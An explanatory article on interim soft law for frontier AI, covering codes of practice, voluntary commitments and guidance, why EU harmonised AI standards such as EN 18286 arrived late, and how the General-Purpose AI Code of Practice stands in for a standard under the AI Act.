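# Interim Rules for Frontier AI Before Technical Standards Exist

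## What is interim soft law, and what does it stand in for?

Interim soft law is the body of non-binding rules that guides developers of the most capable AI models until formal technical standards or binding rules are ready. It consists of codes of practice that companies sign, their public commitments, and guidance that regulators expect to revise. Standards bodies usually need years to agree on a text, while AI developers release more capable models within months, so governments have used measures they could settle sooner. These models are called "frontier AI", a term that Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used in *Frontier AI Regulation* for highly capable, broadly trained models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale.

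### Hard law and soft law

Hard law means statutes, regulations and other rules that bind people and carry legal penalties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) takes as its model case an American statute that caps emissions of a pollutant, and identifies three qualities that make it hard. Residents have a legal duty to respect the cap (obligation). The cap leaves little room for argument about what the duty is (precision). Courts and agencies, rather than the polluters, interpret and enforce the cap (delegation). The paper is about treaties between states, but its scheme fits companies well enough.

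Obligation, precision and delegation each come in degrees and can vary independently. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer sets precise, binding rules but gives almost no authority to third parties. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, has a vague ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which judges have made more precise case by case. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a security accord between East and West, was moderately precise, and its signatories explicitly stated that it had no legal force. Abbott and colleagues put technical standards in the same class as the Helsinki accord, with high precision, low obligation and low delegation.

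Under one definition, a binding treaty counts as soft law if its promises are vague and nobody oversees them. A narrower definition is more useful for AI. Here, soft law means rules that set expectations for conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce directly.

How strict a rule is and whether anyone obeys it are separate matters, and Abbott and colleagues deliberately left both out of their definition. A declaration with no legal force can have the same content as a treaty. A more precise rule also doesn't always have a stronger effect. If drivers normally do 50 miles an hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles an hour less than usual, they will slow down for that sign, but a limit of 55 won't change their speed.

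### Formal standards

A formal standard is a technical document that the members of a recognised standards body have agreed on by consensus. ISO and IEC are the best-known international bodies, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are the European ones. Consensus is hard to reach because ISO/IEC procedures require participants to resolve substantial objections before a text is approved.

European legislation on standards, in the version on EUR-Lex (2024), defines a standard as a specification from a recognised body "with which compliance is not compulsory". A standard binds nobody until someone with authority or bargaining power uses it, for example when a legislator refers to it or a large buyer refuses to deal with suppliers who ignore it. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has requested and cited in support of an EU law, receives a presumption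 of conformity, so authorities assume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers.

*Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's standards body, HZN, classifies standards, codes of practice and regulations as "normative documents" because they all contain rules or guidelines for some activity.

| | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard law | Legislatures, and agencies with powers from them | Everyone within its scope | Fines, orders, lawsuits |
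| Formal standard | Committees of a recognised standards body, by consensus | Nobody, until a law, contract or buyer requires it | Loss of a certificate or of the presumption of conformity |
| Soft law | Agencies, companies, or experts whom a government appoints | Nobody in law, though signatories have given their word | Bad publicity, sometimes closer scrutiny from a regulator |

The word "standard" can be confusing here because lawyers often use it for a loose directive, such as "do not drive recklessly", and use "rule" for a precise one, such as a speed limit. A technical standard is usually much closer to what lawyers call a rule.

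### What a standard adds to a law

Legislators often leave technical details out of statutes. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, give two American examples. Congress named no web standard in the Americans with Disabilities Act, but the implementing rules require websites to conform to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. In the Clean Air Act, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set pollutant levels instead of setting them itself. The legislature sets a goal that can stand for decades, while a technical body writes a pass-or-fail test for products or companies and revises it as the technology changes.

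Watermarking is an example of a goal set before there is a test for meeting it. A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-generated content that lets people identify it later. Lawmakers in the EU and California want watermarks to survive tampering as far as is "technically feasible", but no body has yet set a numerical standard for this. Nemecek and colleagues generated five outputs with each of four watermarking systems from Google and Meta, then ran the detectors before and after routine edits such as paraphrasing, compression or a change of playback speed. The detectors found the mark in 9 of 10 text and audio originals but in only 1 of 20 edited copies. They found it in all 10 image and video originals and in 19 of 20 edited copies.

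Five outputs per system is a tiny sample, so the exact rates mean little, but the gap between the two groups is hard to dismiss. With no agreed threshold, the makers of all four systems could describe their marks as robust. The researchers had to choose their own passing threshold for the image and video systems because Meta had published none.

### From "adequate cybersecurity" to a test

The same problem arises with security, where the stakes for frontier AI are higher. Whoever steals a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, addresses this for general-purpose AI models (those able to do a wide range of tasks) that are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Their providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection"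 for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Act does not specify which threats security must be adequate against or how to measure adequacy, and its preamble helps only a little. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers to consider, and suggests remedies such as access controls "appropriate to the relevant circumstances". An inspector and a company could both read this in good faith and still disagree about whether a particular server is adequately protected. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the duty is high in obligation and delegation and low in precision, like the Sherman Act. They regard that combination as a common and effective response to uncertainty, but it relies on courts and agencies to supply the precision over time, while developers have to secure their servers now.

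A code of practice can make the EU AI Act's requirement of adequate protection more specific before technical standards exist. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories repeat that requirement and promise to specify which attackers their defences should withstand. Under an appendix (also on artificialintelligenceact.eu), they are to encrypt unreleased parameters with at least 256-bit security, give access only to the people and software that need it, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and review the access list at least every six months. An inspector can check for these measures, but some judgement remains because the company itself names the attackers and may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

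Encryption already has a full standard. FIPS 140-3, a US federal standard that adopts an ISO/IEC text, covers the hardware and software modules that encrypt data. Accredited private laboratories test each module, the US standards agency NIST validates the results, and a public registry lists the modules that passed. No AI rules contain the following clause, but it would be easy to write: "The developer shall store model parameters only in encrypted form, using a module with a current FIPS 140-3 validation." An inspector could look up the module in the registry and get a yes-or-no answer that doesn't depend on their opinion of the company.

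The clause is precise because it covers only one lock. A bribed employee could still steal the model from a developer that satisfied it. Replacing the word "adequate" would take many such clauses and a body to decide which ones matter. Interim instruments stand in for that body's work.

### The three interim instruments

A code of practice is a written set of commitments and measures that companies may sign. The current example with the most legal weight is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which includes the security chapter discussed above. Under the AI Act, following this code is one way for a provider to show compliance until a harmonised standard appears. Other codes of practice may have no such link to a statute. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), for example, is voluntary, and the government intends it to contribute to an ETSI standard.

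A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often made at a government's request, with no legal penalty for breaking it. One example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers endorsed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The company tends to decide for itself what keeping a commitment involves, whereas someone else has usually drafted the detailed measures in a code.

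Provisional guidance is a regulator's or agency's non-binding statement of what it expects, open to revision. The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models are an example. Both the guidelines and the AI Act set thresholds for the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computer. Under the Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, according to the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page. Changing the Act's threshold takes a delegated act, a formal piece of secondary legislation, as Soder and Prović point out in *From Code to Compliance* (2025). The Commission can change the guidelines' threshold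 by reissuing the guidelines.

### How to judge an interim instrument

Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight, but it does little to distinguish interim instruments from one another, since all of them score low on it by definition. Their other two qualities, precision and delegation, are more useful. Precision carries over directly as specificity. Delegation is worth splitting in two, because an outsider who can examine a company's conduct and an authority that can punish it are different safeguards, and an instrument may have either without the other. That gives three features: how specific the instrument is, whether anyone outside the company can check its conduct, and what backstop the instrument has.

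A commitment is specific if it leaves honest readers little room to disagree about whether the company has kept it. A pledge to invest in safety research is very vague because almost any spending would satisfy it, whereas a promise to review access rights every six months is quite specific.

Outside checking depends on who checks and who learns the result. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, monitoring with publicity ranks above recommendations with confidential monitoring, and both rank well below binding regulation with central enforcement. The EU code's encryption commitment of "at least 256-bit" is very specific but still hard to check, because outsiders cannot see how a developer stores its files unless the developer or a regulator gives them access. Signatories do describe their security measures in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.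 Such a self-report is better than none but much weaker than an inspection. The appendix also provides for independent security reviews, but only when the company's internal expertise is inadequate.

A backstop is a binding rule or power that applies if a company refuses the voluntary route or the route fails. Soder and Prović describe the Seoul commitments as lacking specific implementation guidance and any oversight mechanism, so a company can abandon them without breaking any law. By contrast, a provider that declines to sign the EU code must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Fines for these providers run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the Act as it stood in July 2026. Soder and Prović add that in extreme cases the AI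 Office can call for a model's removal from the market.

Anderljung and colleagues reached a similar list in 2023, before the Seoul commitments or the EU code existed, when they asked what regulating frontier AI would require. They proposed a process for setting standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. Although the group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who had some reason to prefer self-regulation, it called self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to be enough.

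An instrument that scored highest on all three features would effectively be hard law, and Abbott and colleagues did not treat harder law as better. A loose text may be the only one that parties with diverging interests will all sign, and a precise one can lock in a mistake when nobody yet knows the right test. Parties can also add detail later. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a binding convention made up mostly of general language, and the detailed rules of the Montreal Protocol followed two years later.

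## Why do formal AI standards arrive late?

European standards take six years to develop on average, according to a European Commission estimate reported in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The first standard for the AI Act was faster, taking about three years and five months from the Commission's request to legal effect. But the Commission had allowed only 23 months, and the legal duties the standard was meant to support were due to begin in August 2026. Given the six-year average, the timetable looks to have been unrealistic from the start.

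### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Every harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a formal decision in which the Commission lists the documents it wants and the legal duties they should cover. Before adopting a request, the Commission consults the standards bodies, stakeholder groups and a committee of member states. The standards bodies may then refuse the request. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to work on ten subjects: risk management, dataset quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, providers' quality management, and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system against the rules).

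The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) contains the current list of requested standards. All ten items concern high-risk AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software for hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure. None of the items is about the general-purpose models that frontier developers train.

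A technical committee then drafts the standard. For AI this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts apply to join through their national standards bodies, and working groups write the text. Commission officials attend as "European Counsellors" who observe and advise but do not draft, the European Commission explains in its FAQ on AI standards. The drafters must also include an annex showing which clause of the standard covers which article of the law, because the Commission needs it to assess the standard. The openness of this drafting is in dispute, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

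A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where national standards bodies and other stakeholders comment and the national bodies vote. The committee considers the comments and revises the text. The national bodies then hold a formal vote on the final version, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.

A published standard gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission first checks that the standard matches its request and the law. The presumption of conformity starts on the day of citation, as the European Commission (2026) noted in a decision on other standards. From then on, an authority that doubts a company's compliance has to prove its case.

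These last steps can take years even when the text already exists. EN ISO 20387, a standard for biobanks, which store biological samples, dates from 2020. The European Commission made its request in 2021, CEN added the annex linking the standard to the law in 2024, and the Commission cited the standard in 2026.

The AI Act's first standard, EN 18286, went through the same sequence:

| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
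|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 2023, replaced in June 2025 |
| Drafting | JTC 21 | Until October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies and stakeholders | From 30 October 2025 |
| Approval | National standards bodies | June 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | Commission | 14 October 2026 |

Drafting took about 29 of the 41 months. The enquiry and approval took between seven and eight months, and publication, assessment and citation took four. Faster AI standards would therefore require faster drafting above all.

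### Why the writing is slow

Consensus takes longer when more interests are represented. JTC 21 has the widest participation European AI standardisation has seen, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. Its members come from industry, small firms, universities, NGOs and the organisations the EU funds to represent consumers, workers and other groups.

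If a standard requires human oversight of software that sorts job applications, an employers' group might be satisfied if a recruiter can override the software, while a trade union might want a recruiter to read every rejected application. Both readings are sensible, but the second would cost far more. A standards committee has to choose one or find wording that both sides accept and an auditor can apply.

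AI also lacks the settled practice that standards usually record. The Commission asked for standards that reflect the state of the art, which it defined as capability resting on consolidated findings and "accepted as good practice in technology". Engineers who write a standard for pressure vessels can draw on a century of such practice, but committee members writing one for the robustness of a machine-learning system may first have to agree on what to measure. When the Commission extended the deadline, it acknowledged that the matters were "technically complex and novel".

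The AI Act changed while JTC 21 was working on the standards. It was still a proposal when the Commission sent its request in May 2023. The final text came more than a year later, and the Commission then had to reissue the request to match the adopted articles.

CEN can adopt an international standard whole, and ISO and IEC had published one on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. The Commission, however, decided that the standard's goals and definitions didn't fit the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard. The decision was defensible because a company could follow ISO/IEC 42001 and still miss duties in the Act, but it added to the delay.

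Limited funding may be a smaller cause of delay. The EU pays some experts to work on information technology standards through StandICT.eu, a fellowship programme that has given more than €7 million to over 900 people. That is roughly €8,000 each, enough for a few weeks of a specialist's time, whereas large companies can send staff for years.

### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

CEN and CENELEC told the Commission in September 2024 that work on the standards was well behind schedule, and they then missed the original deadline of April 2025. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request and set a new deadline of 31 August, ten weeks away. It also gave the two bodies two months to submit an updated work programme, so the plan was due at about the same time as the finished standards. It's hard to believe that anyone expected the standards by then. European Parliament Research's *AI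 Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the new deadline too.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish. Comments from the enquiry would go into the next version, which JTC 21 would start preparing straight after publication.

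These measures can be criticized for weakening consensus, which is the main difference between a formal standard and a text written by some experts. Members outside the small group see the draft only after its main choices have been made. A national body that votes yes at the enquiry but asks for changes can no longer insist on them before publication. Companies may start to rely on the text, and the Commission may cite it, while serious comments are left for the second edition.

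CEN-CENELEC says that the measures are temporary and that every draft still passes through the working groups and an enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. It also says it consulted the bodies that represent consumers and other groups. People can therefore comment, but CEN-CENELEC hasn't shown that anyone has to answer the comments in time, and the critics have the better argument on that point. Still, the national bodies kept their power to stop a bad draft, and the realistic alternatives were no standards or technical rules written by the Commission, which would rest on less agreement.

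It is unclear how much time the shortcut saved. EN 18286 was already close to its enquiry when the boards met. When the enquiry opened, the catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), gave a publication date of 31 January 2027, and the standard came out about six months earlier. Part of that six-month difference may come from a cautious estimate. Drafting took most of the 41 months, so the small drafting group probably matters more for the remaining standards than the skipped vote does.

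### Lawmakers postpone the duties

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the August 2026 deadline.

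Late standards were one of several reasons Parliament and Council gave. They also pointed to member states that had not set up their supervisory authorities in time, and to missing common specifications, the technical rules that the Commission may adopt itself when suitable harmonised standards are lacking. The Commission had the power to adopt these specifications as a fallback, but they still had to be drafted.

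The Commission's guidance on high-risk systems was also late. The Act had given it until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Five months after that date, Parliament and Council listed the delay of "alternative guidance" among the reasons the August start was unworkable. They set new dates for further guidance, including 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act with product safety law and 2 September 2027 for a template for monitoring systems after sale. The second date leaves providers three months before the first duties begin. Guidance needs no consensus among national bodies, so slow committees can't fully explain the delay.

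The postponement will have effects after 2027 because a provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The extra sixteen months will increase the number of such systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

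Some manufacturers also lose a cheaper route to market while the standards are missing. Certain product laws let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess its own product without an outside body. If the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only when harmonised standards or common specifications cover all of the Act's requirements for the system itself, so a standard on quality management alone is not enough.

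Parliament and Council have meanwhile added to the backlog by requiring the Commission to request, "without undue delay", further documents to help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety law at the same time. These documents are to build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, nearly all of which JTC 21 has yet to finish.

### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 sets out requirements for a quality management system, meaning a company's written procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring its products. It applies in every sector and supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have such a system. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*). The Commission cited it in a decision that took effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management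 system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*) and announced the citation on 19 October (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*).

EN 18286, the quality management standard, lets an auditor check whether a provider has a procedure for testing accuracy. How to specify a system's accuracy is a separate item on the Commission's list, and as of October 2026 JTC 21 was still working on every item except quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) is therefore generous in claiming that "This standard changes everything". Quality management probably came first because companies in many industries already run such systems, which gave the committee familiar material to adapt, whereas specifications for accuracy or robustness call for judgements that nobody has yet standardised for AI.

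The two bodies were aiming for the end of 2026. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, and if drafts are still unfinished then, the Commission will probably have to extend it again.

### No request for frontier models

European Parliament Research found that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose AI models. The Act allows for one, and a provider that followed a cited harmonised standard would get the same presumption of conformity as a maker of high-risk systems. For now the Commission points providers to the code of practice, which Parliament and Council say has "limited legal effect" because it gives no such presumption.

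If the Commission sent a request in December 2026 and the work went as fast as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would take legal effect around May 2030. That may well be optimistic, because EN 18286 dealt with a familiar kind of document and the risks of frontier models are newer.

JTC 21 is already overloaded, which is a reason to delay requesting a new standard. Standards are also meant to record accepted practice, and researchers are still changing how they test models for dangerous capabilities, so a committee that chose a method now might choose the wrong one. But practice may never settle in a field that keeps changing, and drafting, which takes years, begins only after someone requests the standard.

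Turning to ISO and IEC would not easily avoid the delay. Their projects begin with proposals from their members, so a government can't order a frontier standard from them as the Commission can from CEN. Their main AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work and contains no tests for dangerous capabilities in a model. Even if they wrote a frontier standard, it would not automatically have legal effect in the EU. For high-risk systems, the Commission has told CEN and CENELEC to use international texts only where these are compatible with the AI Act's purpose and approach, and it would presumably say the same about general-purpose models.

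### Four years is about thirteen doublings

Formal standards also arrive late because AI is advancing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

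The Commission wants to cut the average development time of a standard from six years to four. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would double about 13 times in four years, growing roughly 8,000-fold. At the current average of six years, they would double 20 times, growing about a million-fold.

This arithmetic illustrates a mismatch and is no forecast. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, and 8,000 times that would be more than a century of full-time work, a length at which nobody could check the claim. The doubling rate may also change in either direction, and success on software tasks isn't the same as danger. The measured growth is striking enough. Time horizons stood at about an hour in March 2025, a month before the first deadline for the AI Act standards, and the rise to 27 hours took place while CEN and CENELEC were overdue. (METR has since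 moved to harder tasks, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

How much the mismatch matters depends on what a standard contains. A requirement to keep logs, or to record who approved a design change, will make as much sense in 2030 as it does now. Tests of whether a model could help an attacker break into a network may be out of date within a year, because the next model passes all of them or because attackers have changed their methods. EN 18286 is more like the log-keeping rules and should stay useful for longer. Frontier safety depends more on tests and thresholds, and a four-year process suits those much less well.

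### Attempts to go faster

The EU's standards system was also under strain outside AI. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, got its first supporting standard on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, lists poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, "particularly software", among the current law's weaknesses.

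The Commission proposed a replacement on 6 October 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). It would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and clarify when the Commission may fall back on common specifications. Companies could use technical specifications from outside the official European bodies under certain conditions. Other standards organisations could do some of the technical work when a need is urgent or highly specialised. The Commission estimates that the measures would cut the average standard-setting time to four years. Parliament and Council still have to agree, so JTC 21 cannot use any of these measures yet.

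The part most relevant to frontier AI would allow interim deliverables to support conformity while the full standard is still being prepared. For example, if JTC 21 had finished its robustness tests but was still debating documentation, a company might be able to use the tests immediately. The formal system would then produce its own interim rules. Unlike company pledges, these rules would be linked to the law, but they would have less agreement behind them than a finished standard.

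Common specifications are quicker in principle because the Commission adopts them itself. However, the Swedish National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) argues in *Common Specifications* that extending them to more laws before the wider reform is ready risks fragmentation and uncertainty. The Commission also has fewer specialists to call on than a committee like JTC 21, and would probably need to consult largely the same experts to get the details right.

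Two of the proposal's aims are also in tension. The Commission wants to shorten the process while strengthening the duty of standards bodies to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three European business groups welcomed the aims and called for stronger representation of small companies. Wider participation may well make a standard better and fairer, but each added group can raise objections that the committee has to resolve.

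In the United States, NIST has tried to shorten the drafting stage. In a pilot project that it began in 2025, it collects ideas from anyone interested, including people without time to serve on a committee, and turns them into a "zero draft" that it offers to a standards body as a starting point. Early topics include documentation of models and datasets, and methods for testing AI. Drafting was the longest stage for EN 18286, and a committee that starts from a decent draft can skip some of the early argument about scope and structure. The members can still rewrite the text, and they still have to reach consensus on it.

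## How does the EU code of practice work in place of a standard?

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had legal duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the EU has no harmonised standard for these models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to fill the gap until a standard exists.

Negotiators added codes of practice for general-purpose models to the law during the closed talks that produced its final text. Neither the Parliament nor the Council had proposed them. Haste may explain some of the loose wording that lawyers have since had to sort out.

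### The duties and the ways to meet them

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must write technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

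Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it has met these duties "until a harmonised standard is published". A provider that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers. A provider that does neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Article 55(2) repeats the scheme for models with systemic risk.

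The word "published" could cause trouble later. About three months passed between the publication of EN 18286 and its citation in the Official Journal. If a standard for frontier models had the same gap and "published" meant publication by the standards bodies, providers would spend three months unable to rely on the Code and without a presumption from the standard. The sensible reading is that the Code lasts until the citation. Recital 117 of the Act, in the copy kept by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports this, since it ties the switch to a standard that the AI Office has also assessed as suitable. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.)

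### Signing gives no presumption of conformity

Commentators disagree about whether signing the Code also brings a presumption of conformity. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, a guide on EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a website about the law, said that compliance with a code would serve as one. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) likewise describes the Code as an instrument that providers sign "to create a presumption of compliance".

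Following a code of practice does not give a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Article 53(4) grants that presumption only for harmonised standards, though providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. In July 2026, Parliament and the Council confirmed in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, the EU regulation that postponed the duties for high-risk AI, that the codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

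Suppose the AI Office thinks a provider's technical documentation is inadequate. If the provider had followed a cited standard on documentation, the Office would have to prove that the provider was in breach despite following it. A provider that followed the Code can submit its completed forms as evidence, but the Office has no presumption to rebut and may conclude that the forms do not meet Article 53.

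The lack of a presumption of conformity probably makes little practical difference to a signatory that follows the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, judged the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, and the Commission would lose credibility if it fined a company for following it. The lack of a presumption matters more where the Code leaves a choice to the company, because the AI Office can still find that the company chose badly.

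### How the 2026 amendment changed Article 56

Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to help draft a code, and civil society, academics and other companies may support the drafting. The Office appointed independent experts to write this Code. They produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry. Companies lobbied hard over the drafts, and the final version came more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. Even so, the Code took eight months from first draft to final text, while EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation.

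Under the original text of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office and the Board together assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission could also approve the code and give it "general validity within the Union" by adopting an implementing act, which is a binding decision that a committee of member states votes on. The Act never defined general validity. The phrase comes from EU data protection law, where a code with general validity counts in every member state but binds only those who join it.

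The European Union regulation deleted the Commission's power to approve a code, a power it seems never to have used. Parliament and Council reasoned that codes have too little legal effect to need an implementing act. The Commission now assesses by itself whether a code is adequate, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and must publish its assessment. Member states have therefore lost some influence, since their representatives used to assess codes jointly with the Commission and would have voted on any approval, but now only advise.

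Parliament and Council amended Article 56 but not Article 53, and the two are now inconsistent. Article 53(4) still requires alternative means of compliance from providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code. Read literally, that now means every provider, since nobody can approve a code any more. Under the intended reading, given in Recital 41, providers may rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital also appears to contain an error. It refers to Article 54(2), which concerns the representatives that foreign providers must appoint, but the reference must be to Article 55(2).

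After the amendment, the Commission may still impose common rules by implementing act if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds it inadequate, according to *Article 56*, an unofficial copy of the amended text. These rules would bind every provider, including those that refused to sign the code.

It is less clear whether the Commission could still impose common rules if the Code became inadequate in, say, 2028. The article seems to apply the date only to an unfinished code, and the Commission has a standing duty to monitor how well codes work, so a later finding of inadequacy should be enough. Recital 117 applies the date to inadequate codes as well, which would mean that the power lapsed once the Code passed its first assessment. The article should prevail, though a company facing common rules would argue otherwise.

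Article 56 also requires the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes, particularly in light of emerging standards. So the Act's drafters expected the Code to change as standards appeared and eventually be replaced by them.

### Three chapters, twelve commitments

Signatories of the full Code make twelve commitments. Each is a short statement of a goal, followed by more detailed measures for reaching it.

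The transparency chapter has one commitment and includes a standard form on which providers record facts such as a model's size, its training data and the energy it used. The copyright chapter also has one commitment, with measures that include respecting the machine-readable signals websites use to refuse data collection and naming a contact for rightholders' complaints. Both chapters correspond to Article 53 and concern every provider of a general-purpose model.

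The other ten commitments make up the safety and security chapter, which corresponds to Article 55 and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The company writes a safety and security framework describing how it will manage systemic risk. For each model, it then identifies the risks, analyses them (usually by testing the model), and decides whether they are acceptable. It must always consider four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company puts safeguards and security in place and explains its conclusions in a report to the AI Office. The remaining commitments cover who is responsible inside the company, how it reports serious incidents, and what records it keeps.

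The Code's measures vary widely in precision. The security appendix specifies "at least 256-bit" encryption, which an engineer with access could check in an afternoon. By contrast, each company writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It must describe and justify them, but the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and no test score above which a company must hold a model back.

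### Measure 8.1, from wording to evidence

Measure 8.1 is between the measures on encryption and risk acceptance in how specific it is. Signatories promise to define clearly who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The measure divides this work into four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that would satisfy it. The last column of the table below illustrates what an inspector could ask to see.

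| Responsibility | Task | Suggested holder | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body | The committee's mandate and minutes |
| Risk ownership | Manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives who run research or products | Job descriptions, signed release decisions |
| Risk support and monitoring | Help the owners and watch how they do it | An executive who runs neither research nor products | Reporting lines, objections on file |
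| Risk assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements work | Internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Audit reports and management's replies |

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way. The executive who profits from a risk is responsible for managing it, another executive oversees that work, and an auditor who answers to the board checks both.

Measure 1.1 requires the company to describe in its framework how it allocates responsibilities. The company must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so the Office can compare the description with what happened. For example, a developer's head of research might also lead the team that monitors risk. The framework might look complete because it lists four responsibilities and four job titles, but the suggested arrangement excludes this overlap because the head of research would be monitoring their own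 decisions.

A developer that departs from the suggested arrangement wouldn't automatically be in breach. A signatory that follows the arrangement is presumed to have fulfilled the measure, and one with a different structure can make its own case. This presumption covers one measure of the Code and is separate from the presumption of conformity with the Act. The inspector can therefore apply something close to a yes-or-no test to a company that follows the suggestion, but has to use judgement for one that does not.

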